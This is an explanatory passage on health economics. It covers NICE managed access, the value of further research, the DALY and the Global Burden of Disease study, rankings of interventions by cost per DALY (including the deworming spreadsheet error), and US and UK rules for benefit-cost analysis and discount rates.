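For medicines, NICE can offer a compromise called managed access, in which patients get a drug for a limited time while the company collects more evidence. NICE can do this when the drug could plausibly be cost-effective at its current price but the evidence is too uncertain, and new data could resolve the uncertainty within five years. A dedicated fund pays for the drug at a temporary price. When the period ends, NICE must decide whether to recommend the drug for routine use, and cannot recommend managed access again. If NICE does not recommend it, new patients can't have it. A recommendation "only in research" is stricter, because the NHS has no duty to fund the drug.

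In 2012 Claxton, Palmer and colleagues thought that NICE had no credible way to make companies carry out promised research, since withdrawing an approved drug for that reason would seem unethical. The time limit makes the threat of withdrawal more believable, and NICE can also withdraw its guidance if a company breaks the data agreement. Withdrawal would still be painful. *Pharmaceutical value under uncertainty* describes managed entry as a provisional way to balance uncertainty, pressure for access and spending limits until a politically workable decision is possible.

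*Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability* (Paul, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 138 NICE appraisals of cancer medicines. The most common problem was immature survival data, meaning that researchers had not followed patients long enough to know how much longer the drug kept them alive. Even so, entries to the Cancer Drugs Fund, the managed access scheme for cancer, have fallen since peaking between 2017 and 2019. Paul and colleagues link the fall to more flexible commercial deals, which give companies another route to approval.

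A discount can make research unnecessary. If the company in the example cut its price by £12,500 per patient, the NHS would break even in the bad case and gain £30,000 in the good one. It would adopt the drug whatever the research found, so further evidence would have no value for this decision. A smaller discount would make adoption more attractive but still leave a loss in the bad case.

Collecting data during routine care may not resolve much of the uncertainty either. *The evolution of cancer therapies and their Implications for health technology assessment*, a 2026 review, found that managed entry with further research has reduced uncertainty and led to approvals in Australia, but that patient registries are still of limited use because they have no control group and record data inconsistently. A registry of patients who all take the drug is a poor substitute for a trial when the uncertainty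 is about how the drug compares with the alternative.

### A test in cancer research

Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tested whether such estimates would change the choices of a research committee. SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials, has an executive committee that decides which proposals to send to the National Cancer Institute for funding. Its members scored nine proposals from 1 (best) to 5, saw an estimate of each trial's value, and scored them again. Four of the results were:

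| Proposed trial | Estimated value of the research | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin | $16.4bn | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder cancer | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Stomach cancer | −$1.1bn | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal cancer | −$2.1bn | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Scores changed for eight of the nine proposals. The bladder trial rose from joint fifth to joint first, and the stomach trial fell from joint second to seventh. With a fixed budget, such changes could decide which trials get money. However, the committee didn't reverse any decision to approve or reject a proposal, and the trial with by far the highest estimated value kept its poor score. The study also had no comparison group, so some scores might have changed on a second look anyway. Afterwards, 42% of the members surveyed supported using the estimates routinely, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed.

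The negative values are surprising, since a payer can ignore unwelcome information. They probably arise because American doctors may adopt an effective drug even when it costs more than the health it adds is worth. When Carlson and colleagues counted only the health benefits, all nine trials had a positive value. Some investigators complained that the full estimates, which included costs, unfairly marked down their trials because the drugs they were testing had high prices.

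### When the model may be wrong

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis deals with parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the model itself, such as which disease stages to include or what to assume happens after a trial ends.

In the example, the two possible gains could come from two models of the same drug. Suppose patients gained 0.3 QALYs during a short trial. The total gain is 0.3 if the benefit stops when the trial ends, but it could be 1.5 if the benefit lasts for years. An analyst who assumes a lasting benefit might find that nearly every draw favours adoption and that further research is worth almost nothing. One who assumes the benefit stops might be just as sure that the drug is a bad buy. Neither analyst would see that finding out which assumption is right is worth up to £6,250 per patient. Stevenson, Tappenden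 and Squires warn in *Uncertainty within pharmaceutical funding decisions* that the true uncertainty around health spending decisions tends to be larger than analysts estimate.

NICE asks companies to show results under several plausible assumptions, including that the benefit stops, fades or continues. An analyst can also give each model a probability and average the results. In the example, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of a lasting benefit is above about 42%. NICE calls such a threshold a "switching value". It is useful because a committee may be able to agree that the probability is above 42% without agreeing on its exact value.

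Analysts still have to supply the probabilities, often without data. *Adopting life-cycle HTA* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate the value of further research on a cancer drug using the public review by Canada's drug agency. The review lacked 34% of the inputs the model needed, including how long patients survive on standard care.

When data are missing, NICE recommends expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgement into probabilities. Typically, an analyst gives several doctors the same summary of the evidence and questions them separately, so that the most confident doesn't sway the rest. Each might spread 20 counters over possible ranges for the share of patients who will be alive in ten years. Placing five counters on "20% to 30%" would mean the doctor sees a one in four chance that the share falls in that range. The analyst fits a distribution to each doctor's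 answers, then averages the distributions or asks the group to discuss their differences and agree on one.

Averaging experts' estimates can hide how much the decision depends on the choice of experts. If one doctor gives a 70% chance that the drug's benefit lasts and another gives 20%, the average of 45% is just enough to justify adoption. Without the first doctor, the NHS would turn the drug down. When experts can't even agree on the possible outcomes, which is called deep uncertainty, there may be no sensible distribution to average.

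## Measuring the burden of disease

Burden-of-disease studies estimate how much health people lose to a disease, whether or not anyone can treat it, whereas health technology assessment estimates how much health a particular treatment adds. WHO and many health ministries use these estimates of lost health to compare problems as different as malaria, back pain and road accidents.

### The DALY

The unit of burden is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness:

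DALYs = years of life lost (YLLs) + years lived with disability (YLDs)

YLLs = number of deaths × years a person of that age could still expect to live

YLDs = number of people with the condition × its disability weight

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, the reverse of the QALY scale. "Disability" here means any loss of health, including a short illness.

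Suppose 200,000 people in a country have diabetes. Of these, 150,000 have no complications (disability weight 0.05) and 50,000 have nerve damage (disability weight 0.13). During the year, the disease kills 600 people aged 70 and 100 people aged 45.

| Loss | Calculation | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes without complications | 150,000 × 0.05 | 7,500 |
| Diabetes with nerve damage | 50,000 × 0.13 | 6,500 |
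| Deaths at 70, with 20 years left | 600 × 20 | 12,000 |
| Deaths at 45, with 44 years left | 100 × 44 | 4,400 |
| Total | | 30,400 |

Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, estimate that diabetes caused 90.2 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) worldwide in 2023. Of these, 44.2 million came from living with the disease, so counting only deaths would miss about half the harm.

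Many people have several conditions at once, and adding the weights could give a total above 1, which would count someone as worse off than dead. The researchers instead multiply the fractions of full health that each condition would leave. Someone with two conditions weighted 0.3 and 0.2 keeps 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of full health, so the combined weight is 0.44 rather than 0.5.

Remaining life expectancy comes from one standard for the whole world, so a death at 45 counts the same in Chad as in Japan, even though the person in Chad would probably have had fewer years left to live.

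### Where the weights come from

For the 1990s version, researchers asked a small group of health professionals to value 22 conditions. *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making* (Fox-Rushby, 2002) describes the two kinds of question they used, known as person trade-offs. One compared extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people with the condition. If a doctor thought a year of life for 1,000 healthy people was worth the same as a year for 2,000 blind people, the weight for blindness was 1 − 1,000/2,000 = 0.5.

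The other question compared extending healthy people's lives with curing the condition. If the same doctor valued a year of life for 1,000 healthy people as much as a year of sight for 5,000 blind people, the weight was 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. The researchers made participants reconcile conflicting answers like these, then took the group's median. They divided the scale into seven bands and sorted several hundred other conditions into them.

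Fox-Rushby reports strong objections to this procedure. Its first question invites people to put a lower value on saving someone with a disability, and a few English-speaking professionals answered on behalf of patients everywhere.

Since its 2010 round, the study has surveyed the public in several countries instead. Interviewers describe two people with different health problems and ask which is healthier. The more respondents agree, the further apart the study places the weights of the two conditions. Further questions, which compare preventing deaths with preventing illness, fix the weights on the scale from 0 to 1. Asking who is healthier avoids asking whose life is worth more, but most respondents still have no experience of the conditions.

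### Age weights and discounting

The 1990s DALY also weighted years of life by age. The weight for a year lived at age *x* was 0.1658 × *x* × e^(−0.04*x*), which is about 0.7 at age 5, 1.5 at age 25 and 0.7 at age 70. The designers argued that young adults are more productive and more likely to be caring for children or elderly relatives, so their illness also harms other people.

The designers also discounted future years at 3% a year. Leaving age weights aside, the death of a baby with 80 years ahead of it then counted as about 30 lost years, and the death of someone with 25 years left as about 17.5. Discounting therefore reduced the ratio between the two deaths from 3.2 to 1.7.

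Critics thought the age weights might count the same thing twice, since older people already have more disability. According to Fox-Rushby, the 3% discount rate was supported by little evidence and was unlikely to match preferences around the world. Analysts used different combinations of weights and called all the results DALYs, which made studies hard to compare.

The 2010 Global Burden of Disease study dropped both age weighting and discounting. Its leaders wanted the DALY to describe how much health people lose, and to let users of the figures decide whose years matter more. Analysts who calculate a treatment's cost per DALY often still discount, so their DALYs may not be the same as those in a burden table.

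### The Global Burden of Disease study

The DALY first appeared in *Investing in Health*, the World Bank's *World Development Report* for 1993. The report drew on the first Global Burden of Disease study, by Chris Murray of Harvard University and Alan Lopez of WHO, which covered 106 conditions in eight regions for 1990 (Bhutta, 2025, *Global Burden of Disease 2023*). Earlier researchers had looked at single causes (Murray and Lopez, 2017, *Measuring global health*). If specialists in each disease make separate estimates, their totals can add up to more deaths than actually occurred. The study prevents this by assigning each death to one cause.

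The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington now runs the study. Its newest round, GBD 2023, came out in October 2025 and covers 375 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories.

Many of those countries register only some of their deaths and have few surveys of illness, so the researchers fill the gaps with statistical models. For a disease such as diabetes, they first make the existing data comparable. If one survey defined the disease differently, they use data from places with figures for both definitions to estimate how much the difference matters, then adjust the survey's result. They also scale up hospital records from places where many sick people never reach a hospital.

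A regression model then estimates how many people have the disease in each country, year and age group. It requires the numbers of new cases, existing cases, recoveries and deaths to be consistent with each other. If 1,000 people a year develop an illness that lasts ten years on average, about 10,000 should have it at any time, so a survey that finds 3,000 is suspect. Where a country has little or no data, the model relies on patterns in similar countries and on predictors of the disease.

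For a country without surveys, the "burden" of a disease is a model's prediction. If that burden appears to rise with obesity, the pattern may only reflect an assumption in the model. The published ranges give some idea of the uncertainty. For the world in 2023, the 95% interval is 1.78 to 1.84 billion for years of life lost, but 0.76 to 1.28 billion for years lived with disability.

Hay and colleagues estimate a total of 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, about 65% of them from early death. The leading causes were:

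| Cause | DALYs (millions) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 | 176–209 |
| Disorders of newborns | 170 | 159–183 |
| Stroke | 157 | 141–172 |
| Lower respiratory infections | 98.7 | 87.7–112 |
| Diabetes | 90.2 | 75.2–107 |

The total burden was 6.1% higher than in 2010 because the world's population had grown and aged, but the age-adjusted rate per person fell by 12.6%. Low back pain, depression and anxiety were the biggest causes of disability. Together they accounted for about 182 million years lived with disability, though none would rank high as a cause of death.

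The study also assigns burden to risk factors by estimating how much smaller the burden would be if everyone's exposure were at the safest level. High blood pressure accounts for 8.4% of all DALYs on this measure, or about 235 million. No programme could give everyone ideal blood pressure, so a health service could avert far fewer DALYs than this.

### Why a large burden may be a poor reason to spend

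Alan Williams, a health economist at the University of York who helped to develop the QALY, thought the whole exercise was a mistake as a guide to spending. His objection in *Calculating the global burden of disease* (1999) is the marginal reasoning of economics applied to health statistics. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. A health service with a fixed budget should gain as much health as it can.
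2. To do that, it must know how much health the next pound would gain in each possible use.
3. Total burden doesn't measure this. It includes harm that nobody knows how to prevent, and leaves out harm that existing programmes already prevent.
4. So dividing money by burden can waste it, and once the service knows what the next pound would achieve, the total adds nothing to the decision.

In the earlier example of a common and a rare disease, giving all the new money to the disease that caused more deaths prevented fewer than half as many deaths as the best split.

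Mooney and Wiseman (2000) argued in a *Guest editorial* that calculating burden wastes the time of scarce analysts, particularly in developing countries. Those countries were under pressure to calculate it. Fox-Rushby notes that the World Bank tied loans to calculating DALYs, and that burden estimates, combined with cost-effectiveness figures, had shaped packages of essential health services in more than 20 countries.

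Murray and Lopez replied to Williams in *Progress and directions in refining the Global Burden of Disease approach* (2000). Williams answered the same year in *Comments on the response by Murray and Lopez*, and he remained opposed to burden studies. Lopez later defended the study in *The evolution of the Global Burden of Disease framework*, calling reliable, comparable information on the causes of disease a critical input for debates about priorities. This is a weaker claim than the one Williams attacked, because an input to a debate need not be a formula for dividing money. The 1993 report combined burden with cost-effectiveness, using the DALY for both.

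Williams is right about how to divide a budget, and those who defend burden figures by pairing them with cost-effectiveness largely concede his point. But his second step depends on someone having already worked out what the next pound would do for every disease. Nobody has, and burden figures can help to decide which diseases to investigate. They revealed how much harm depression and back pain do, which death statistics had hidden. They also give an upper limit on the benefit of any remedy, since curing a disease that causes 100,000 DALYs a year cannot avert more than that. Fox-Rushby agrees that burden is not a sufficient basis for allocating money, but accepts that it is useful for planning to eradicate a disease or for estimating the need for palliative care.

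The complaint about wasted effort is weaker than it was in 2000, because a ministry can now use the study's published estimates for its country. The estimates for a poor country may be based mainly on other countries' data, though, so a new local survey or trial could be more useful than a more elaborate model.

### Harm that has not happened yet

Burden tables count harm in the year it happens, which makes them a bad guide to rare disasters. The study's figures for injuries jump in 1994, largely because of the Rwandan genocide, and then fall back. Covid-19 caused no burden before the pandemic. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* ranks it as the leading cause of death in 2021 and the 20th in 2023. Someone who allocated money according to the latest table would have spent nothing on preparing for a coronavirus in 2019, a great deal after the deaths had occurred,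 and little now. The danger of a new pandemic can hardly have changed that much in four years.

Success in controlling a disease can have the same effect. Fan and colleagues suggest that some governments may have cut malaria control too early because falling case numbers made the disease less visible. They recommend counting expected losses instead, as they did when they estimated the burden of pandemic influenza at 720,000 deaths and about $500 billion a year.

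They divided pandemics into moderate and severe ones. Six influenza pandemics since the 1700s were moderate, each killing between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. The 1918 pandemic was severe, killing at least 20 million of the 1.83 billion people then alive, or 1.1%, and probably many more.

Fan and colleagues estimated the probabilities with an exceedance curve, a method from insurance that gives the chance, in any year, of a pandemic at least as bad as a given severity. In a model built for insurers, the yearly chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 is 0.5% to 1%, or one every 100 to 200 years on average. There are too few historical cases to estimate the chance of anything worse, so the researchers fitted their curve to simulated pandemics. The curve has a fat tail, which means extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the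 average. At the severe end, a pandemic with at least twice the death rate is only about 2.5 times less likely.

Averaged over all years, severe pandemics kill 0.93 people per 10,000 each year and moderate ones 0.05. Multiplying the sum, 0.98, by a world population of about 7.35 billion gives the 720,000 deaths. That is about 1.2% of the 61 million deaths from all causes that WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* gives for 2023.

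About 95% of the expected deaths come from severe pandemics. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that a pandemic like the one in 1918 would have killed 21 to 33 million people in 2015. If the chance of such a pandemic is 0.5% to 1% a year, it adds 105,000 to 330,000 expected deaths a year. More than half the total must therefore come from pandemics of other sizes, including some worse than any on record.

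To put a money value on the deaths, the researchers used the value of a statistical life, adjusted for age and income. Most of the expected deaths are in poorer countries:

| Countries by income | Expected deaths a year | Expected loss, % of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 120,000 | 1.1 |
| Lower-middle | 390,000 | 1.6 |
| Upper-middle | 180,000 | 1.0 |
| High | 28,000 | 0.3 |

Subtracting roughly $80 billion for lost income from the $500 billion leaves $420 billion, or about $580,000 per death. That is far below the $10 million or so that US agencies use. At the US figure, the deaths alone would come to $7.2 trillion a year, so the $500 billion depends heavily on how much lower the method's value per death is in poor countries.

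Covid-19 allows a rough check. WHO estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths in its first two years, or about 0.19% of the world's population. That share is between those of the moderate pandemics and the 1918 pandemic, and the death toll equals about 20 years of expected deaths from influenza.

Covid-19 did much more economic damage than the earlier studies would have suggested. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the pandemic would cause $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, more than 170 times the expected annual loss of $80 billion. The World Bank had estimated that a pandemic as severe as 1918 might cut world output by about 5%. In 2020, output was about 6% below what forecasters had expected, although Covid-19 killed a far smaller share of the population than the 1918 influenza.

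At $580,000 per death, the 14.9 million deaths add about $8.6 trillion, for a total of about $22 trillion. One such pandemic every 45 years would by itself cause an expected loss of $500 billion a year. A single event can't show how often pandemics happen, but this one suggests that the $500 billion estimate is too low, especially as it covers only influenza and Covid-19 came from a coronavirus. *Global health 2050* describes a newer assessment by Madhav and colleagues, who simulated tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics, starting when an infection passes from animals to people.

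## Ranking health interventions by cost per DALY

The Disease Control Priorities project, which the World Bank started in 1993, estimates the extra cost per DALY averted for each intervention, much as NICE calculates the cost per QALY. A burden table shows only how many healthy years a country loses to a disease such as malaria, while these estimates show what it would cost to save some of them.

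*The Future of Disease Control Priorities* describes the basic method as finding the largest burdens, then applying the most cost-effective interventions to them. Taken literally, this gives burden the role in spending decisions that Williams objected to. The second edition also estimated the avertable burden, meaning the DALYs that countries would avert by reaching another 20% of the people who need an intervention. A health ministry needs this figure as well as the cost per DALY, because a cost-effective intervention is of limited use if it can avert few additional DALYs.

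The first edition appeared in 1993 and the second in 2006. The third, by more than 500 contributors, came out in nine volumes between 2015 and 2018. A fourth is under way but has not yet produced a new general ranking.

### From bednets to brain surgery

In the second edition, Laxminarayan, Chow and Shahid-Salles, in *Intervention Cost-Effectiveness*, brought together estimates for 319 interventions in low- and middle-income countries. Some of them were:

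| Intervention | Cost per DALY averted (2001 US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deworming schoolchildren | 2–9 |
| Insecticide-treated bednets | 5–17 |
| Standard tuberculosis treatment | 5–35 |
| HIV drugs, where patients take them reliably | 350–500 |
| Older antidepressants | 478–1,288 |
| A newer schizophrenia drug with family therapy | 10,232–14,481 |
| Deep-brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease | 31,000 |

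In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2013) argued that this spread makes cost-effectiveness a moral imperative. He took 108 interventions from the second edition and found that $1,000 averted between 0.02 and 300 DALYs, with a median of 5. The same money would therefore do about 15,000 times as much good if moved from the worst intervention to the best, and 60 times as much if moved from the median to the best.

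Part of this spread must be error. If all 108 interventions really cost $100 per DALY, but some estimates were ten times too high and others ten times too low, the table would still show a hundredfold difference. The interventions at the top are also the most likely to have errors in their favour. Ord allows for this by supposing that the best intervention is ten times worse than it looks and the worst is ten times better, which still leaves a 150-fold difference.

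A statistical correction gives a similar answer. Suppose the errors and the real differences both follow bell curves of the same width on a logarithmic scale. An intervention that looks 60 times better than the median is then probably only about 8 times better (the square root of 60), and the 15,000-fold range shrinks to about 120-fold. So the differences are probably real and large, but the exact multiples are unreliable. Laxminarayan and colleagues ask readers to trust only the order of magnitude, because much of the data was weak and most of the estimates had no uncertainty analysis.

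Even a perfectly measured spread in cost per DALY would not show how much a health ministry could gain by moving its whole budget, because an intervention's cost per DALY can rise as it expands. Speed bumps cost less than $5 per DALY at the most dangerous junctions, which account for 10% of junction deaths, but they presumably cost more per DALY elsewhere. Nearly all the estimates assume that the price stays the same however much a country buys, so they are useful mainly for modest expansions. Laxminarayan and colleagues describe a Harvard University study of 185 lifesaving measures in the United States, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved another 636,000 years. That would have roughly doubled the benefit, a large gain but far less than 15,000-fold.

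Cost per DALY also varies by region. Tetanus vaccination cost less than $14 per DALY in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, but more than $15,000 in Europe and Central Asia.

### The deworming error

According to the second edition, treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY, making it the second most cost-effective intervention in the collection. In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind this figure and found five errors. Correcting all five raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* explains the errors in detail, and the scholars who made the estimate confirmed the main ones.

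Nearly all the benefit in the original calculation came from curing one symptom, the mental impairment that roundworm causes in some children. For Latin America, the spreadsheet assumed that 45,060 of 208,530 treated children had this symptom. It gave the symptom a disability weight of 0.463, not far below the 0.6 for blindness, although the impairment amounts to only 5 to 10 IQ points. Three of the errors were behind these numbers:

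- The source table listed children at risk of the symptom, and only about 5% of them actually had it. Counting them all as ill overstated the number of cases by a factor of 20.
- The table gave rates among children aged 5 to 14. The spreadsheet applied them to a population of all ages and then assigned every case to the children, which overstated the number by a further factor of about 5.
- The official list of disability weights had swapped the weights for mental impairment and for blockage of the intestines. The correct weight was 0.024. WHO had fixed the mistake in its own spreadsheets, but the published list still contained it.

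With the original inputs, these children lose about 20,900 DALYs a year to the symptom (45,060 × 0.463). With the correct inputs, about 470 children have it and they lose about 11 DALYs. That is a 1,900-fold difference, but the total cost per DALY rose only 96-fold because deworming also relieves other symptoms. The other two errors were in the whipworm figures, where the spreadsheet had two weights swapped and a duration of 0.05 years instead of one year.

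GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* lists the results it got along the way:

| Version of the calculation | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| Only the roundworm weight corrected | $23.92 |
| Only the numbers of cases and the whipworm weights corrected | $256 |
| All of these corrected | $529 |
| Whipworm duration corrected too | $326 |
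| Lasting effects on children included | $138 |

On Ord's scale, the published figure amounts to 293 DALYs per $1,000 and the corrected one to 3, which is below the median. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic. Its own best estimate at the time was $30 to $80 per DALY, and it still considered deworming promising. Much of the case for deworming rests on the possibility that treated children earn more as adults, a benefit that DALYs do not measure.

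A burden table could have exposed the mistake. If 22% of Latin America's 110 million children aged 5 to 14 had a disability with a weight of 0.463, they would lose 11.2 million DALYs a year. The official estimate of the age group's loss from roundworm, counting every symptom, was 31,000. Yet the chapter had 18 authors, and other researchers cited the figure for five years without noticing. GiveWell found the errors only after corresponding with six scholars over several months. It had already learned that a misplaced decimal point had changed the published cost of treating schistosomiasis, another worm disease, from $336 to $3.36. A later volunteer check found another, smaller error in the second edition's spreadsheet (GiveWell, 2013).

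GiveWell concluded that it should rely less on such estimates and look for strong evidence. It argued that correcting the simple estimates would make them more complicated, so even fewer outsiders could check them. Carl Shulman replied in a comment that the project's main grant of $3.5 million was tiny compared with the billions spent on aid, and that paying independent teams to look for flaws in the top-ranked estimates would greatly improve them. His proposal seems the better response to arithmetic mistakes, which a specialist with access to the spreadsheet could have caught. It doesn't address GiveWell's other worry, that reasonable changes in the assumptions can change an estimate greatly. Even the corrected calculation ranged from $77 per DALY in East Asia to $412 in the Middle East and North Africa.

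The third edition lists a combined treatment for intestinal worms and schistosomiasis at $114 per DALY, based on a programme in Côte d'Ivoire. The second edition gave $8 to $19 for the same combination.

### Updated prices and WHO's threshold

*Ranking 93 health interventions for low- and middle-income countries by cost-effectiveness* (Horton, Gelband and colleagues, 2017), written for the third edition, drew on 149 studies published since 2000. More than half of the interventions cost less than $200 per DALY. Some rankings had changed a lot since 2006. School health programmes for adolescents lost their high rank because researchers in newer studies were more cautious about the programmes' lasting effects, while vaccines against pneumonia and a common cause of diarrhoea rose because Gavi, an international buyer, had negotiated lower prices. *Details of Interventions Included in Figures 7.1,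 7.2, 7.3, and 7.4* (Horton, 2018) puts the two vaccines at $103 per DALY in low-income countries, which can buy at Gavi's prices, and $2,018 in upper-middle-income countries, which pay the market price.

A ranking built from published studies covers only the interventions that researchers chose to study. Donors had been interested mainly in infections and childbirth, and manufacturers pay for studies of drugs and vaccines but rarely for studies of behaviour change. Horton and colleagues found no studies of treatment for childhood cancer.

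WHO's own programme, WHO-CHOICE, avoids some of these problems by estimating the costs and effects of many interventions with one method. It can also assess interventions in combination, which accounts for overlaps that a list of separate studies could easily leave out. Suppose nets alone would avert 100 DALYs in a village and spraying houses alone would avert 80, but the two together would avert only 140 because they protect some of the same people. Where people already have nets, spraying averts only 40 more DALYs, so it costs twice as much per DALY averted as it would on its own.

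However, such a large exercise is expensive to repeat. WHO-CHOICE also reports costs for groups of countries in "international dollars", which adjust for differences in local prices such as salaries. Horton and colleagues could not readily convert these into the ordinary US dollars that Disease Control Priorities uses, so the two sets of results are hard to combine.

WHO used to call an intervention "very cost-effective" if it cost less than one year's national income per person for each DALY averted, and "cost-effective" if it cost less than three times that. It has since abandoned these thresholds as a rule for spending. Poor countries could not afford everything that passed, which was also the problem with willingness-to-pay thresholds in the NHS. Horton and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of national income per person is closer to what these countries can pay per DALY. In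 a country with an income of $1,000 per person, that means $500, while the old rule allowed up to $3,000.

### Packages and protection from medical bills

A country can't simply buy interventions one by one from the top of a list, because many of them share staff and buildings. An operating theatre used for caesareans can also be used to treat road injuries. The third edition therefore grouped interventions into 21 essential packages, each covering one profession or field, such as surgery or cancer. Merging them gave a model list of 218 health services for lower-middle-income countries. *Country readiness and prerequisites for successful design and transition to implementation* describes a smaller list of the 108 highest-priority services, for countries that could not afford all 218. Shelton (2018) points out in *At Last! Universal Health Coverage That Prioritizes Health Impact* that even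 this basic package has a formidable price.

The third edition also introduced extended cost-effectiveness analysis, which counts protection from ruinous medical bills as well as health, and examines how the gains are divided between rich and poor. Suppose 500 people a year need an operation that costs $200. Half of them pay for it themselves, which pushes 120 families into poverty, and the other half go without. If the government pays for everyone, it spends $100,000, but only the 250 people who would have gone without gain health. If the operation averts 4 DALYs for each of them, the total is 1,000, at $100 per DALY.

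| For $100,000 | DALYs averted | Cost per DALY | Families kept out of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free operations | 1,000 | $100 | 120 |
| A vaccine | 1,250 | $80 | 10 |

An ordinary ranking would put the vaccine first and count half the spending on operations as wasted, since it pays for care that people would have bought anyway. The extended analysis also counts the families which that half keeps out of poverty. Choosing the operations averts 250 fewer DALYs than choosing the vaccine but keeps 110 more families out of poverty, a trade-off of about 2.3 DALYs per family. Ministers can use the method to see the size of this trade-off, but it doesn't determine whether the trade-off is worth making.

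### Malawi's package

Malawi used estimates of cost per DALY to design its Essential Health Package, the list of services that its government aims to provide. *A one stop shop for cost-effectiveness evidence?* (Arnold, Griffin and colleagues, 2019) reports that supplying bednets to every household that needed them would cost $13.4 million, at $33 per DALY averted. This implies about 406,000 DALYs averted. After subtracting the health that the money could have bought elsewhere, the net gain would be 228,000 DALYs. But Malawi had enough clinics and health workers to reach only about 56% of these households, which reduced the net gain to 128,000 DALYs.

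The third edition put the cost of nets at $61 to $94 per DALY, two to three times Malawi's figure. The gap was far larger for caesareans in obstructed labour. Malawi used a Zambian study that put the cost at $11 per DALY, whereas the third edition gave $1,600 to $2,600 for low- and middle-income countries as a whole. Arnold and colleagues traced the third edition's range to a model of 49 countries, which put the cost in Malawi at $274. The Zambian study counted babies as well as mothers and found that each operation averted 27 DALYs, while the model counted only mothers and found 0.48. Neither result was an arithmetic mistake, but someone who saw only the final ratios could not have known why they differed.

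The fourth edition, run by the University of Bergen in Norway, focuses more on how countries make and carry out such decisions. In its first volume, *Country-Led Priority Setting for Health* (March 2025), Alwan, Mirutse and colleagues find that most countries still borrow cost-effectiveness estimates from elsewhere, that packages have rarely attracted new money, and that many governments have failed to put theirs into practice. The second volume, on pandemics, followed in September 2025. The third of the four planned volumes was still forthcoming in August 2026, according to the University of Bergen's *Interventions Outside the Health Care System*. It will cover policies such as road safety and cleaner air, and will use benefit-cost analysis because many of their benefits are not health gains.

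## Official rules for benefit-cost analysis

Benefit-cost analysis values deaths, travel time and pollution in money, so governments can use it for decisions that a cost per DALY doesn't cover. The results depend on choices such as the discount rate, and an agency free to make those choices case by case could pick the ones that favor its preferred policy. The US and UK governments therefore make many of them centrally. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's office, sets the rules in Circular A-4 for agencies that make regulations. In the UK, HM Treasury sets them in the Green Book, which it expects departments to use for regulations as well as spending.

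US agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. An analyst starts with a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the rule. The analyst then lists several options, estimates what each would change, and puts money values on the changes as far as possible.

Suppose a vehicle safety rule would cost $400 million a year and prevent 50 deaths. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL) for 2024 was $13.7 million, so the benefits would be $685 million and the net benefit $285 million. A weaker version would cost $150 million and prevent 40 deaths, for a net benefit of $398 million. The weaker version is better by this measure because the stronger rule's ten additional prevented deaths would cost $25 million each, which is more than the VSL.

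Circular A-4 lets each agency choose its own value of a statistical life (VSL). Its 2003 text notes that most studies put the figure between $1 million and $10 million. EPA's central figure is $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or about $12 million now. The UK's Department for Transport values preventing a road death at roughly £2 million. The 2022 Green Book used willingness to pay to value a QALY at £70,000, twice the top of NICE's current range.

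### Discount rates and long horizons

OMB replaced the 2003 text of Circular A-4 in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most other final rules from January 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and restore the 2003 text. Cordes, one of OMB's eight peer reviewers, still supports a revision, with caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

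Under the 2003 text, analysts report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate is roughly what savers earned on government debt, and suits rules whose costs reduce people's consumption. The higher rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital, and suits rules that displace business investment. The 2023 revision replaced both with 2%. OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) derives this from the average return on ten-year government bonds over 30 years, which was 1.7% after inflation, plus 0.3 percentage points to convert to a different measure of inflation.

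The UK Treasury used 3.5% from 2003 until October 2026. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets out the calculation behind it:

Rate = impatience + catastrophic risk + (loss of value per 1% rise in income × yearly growth) = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%

The last term reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Catastrophic risk is an allowance for disruptions, such as natural disasters, that appraisals normally leave out.

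The rate fell to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75, because uncertainty about the right future rate justifies a lower rate for distant years. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 6%, £100 due in a century is worth either £37 or 29 pence today. The average is about £18.60, which is what a constant rate of 1.7% would give, far below the 3.5% midpoint of the two rates.

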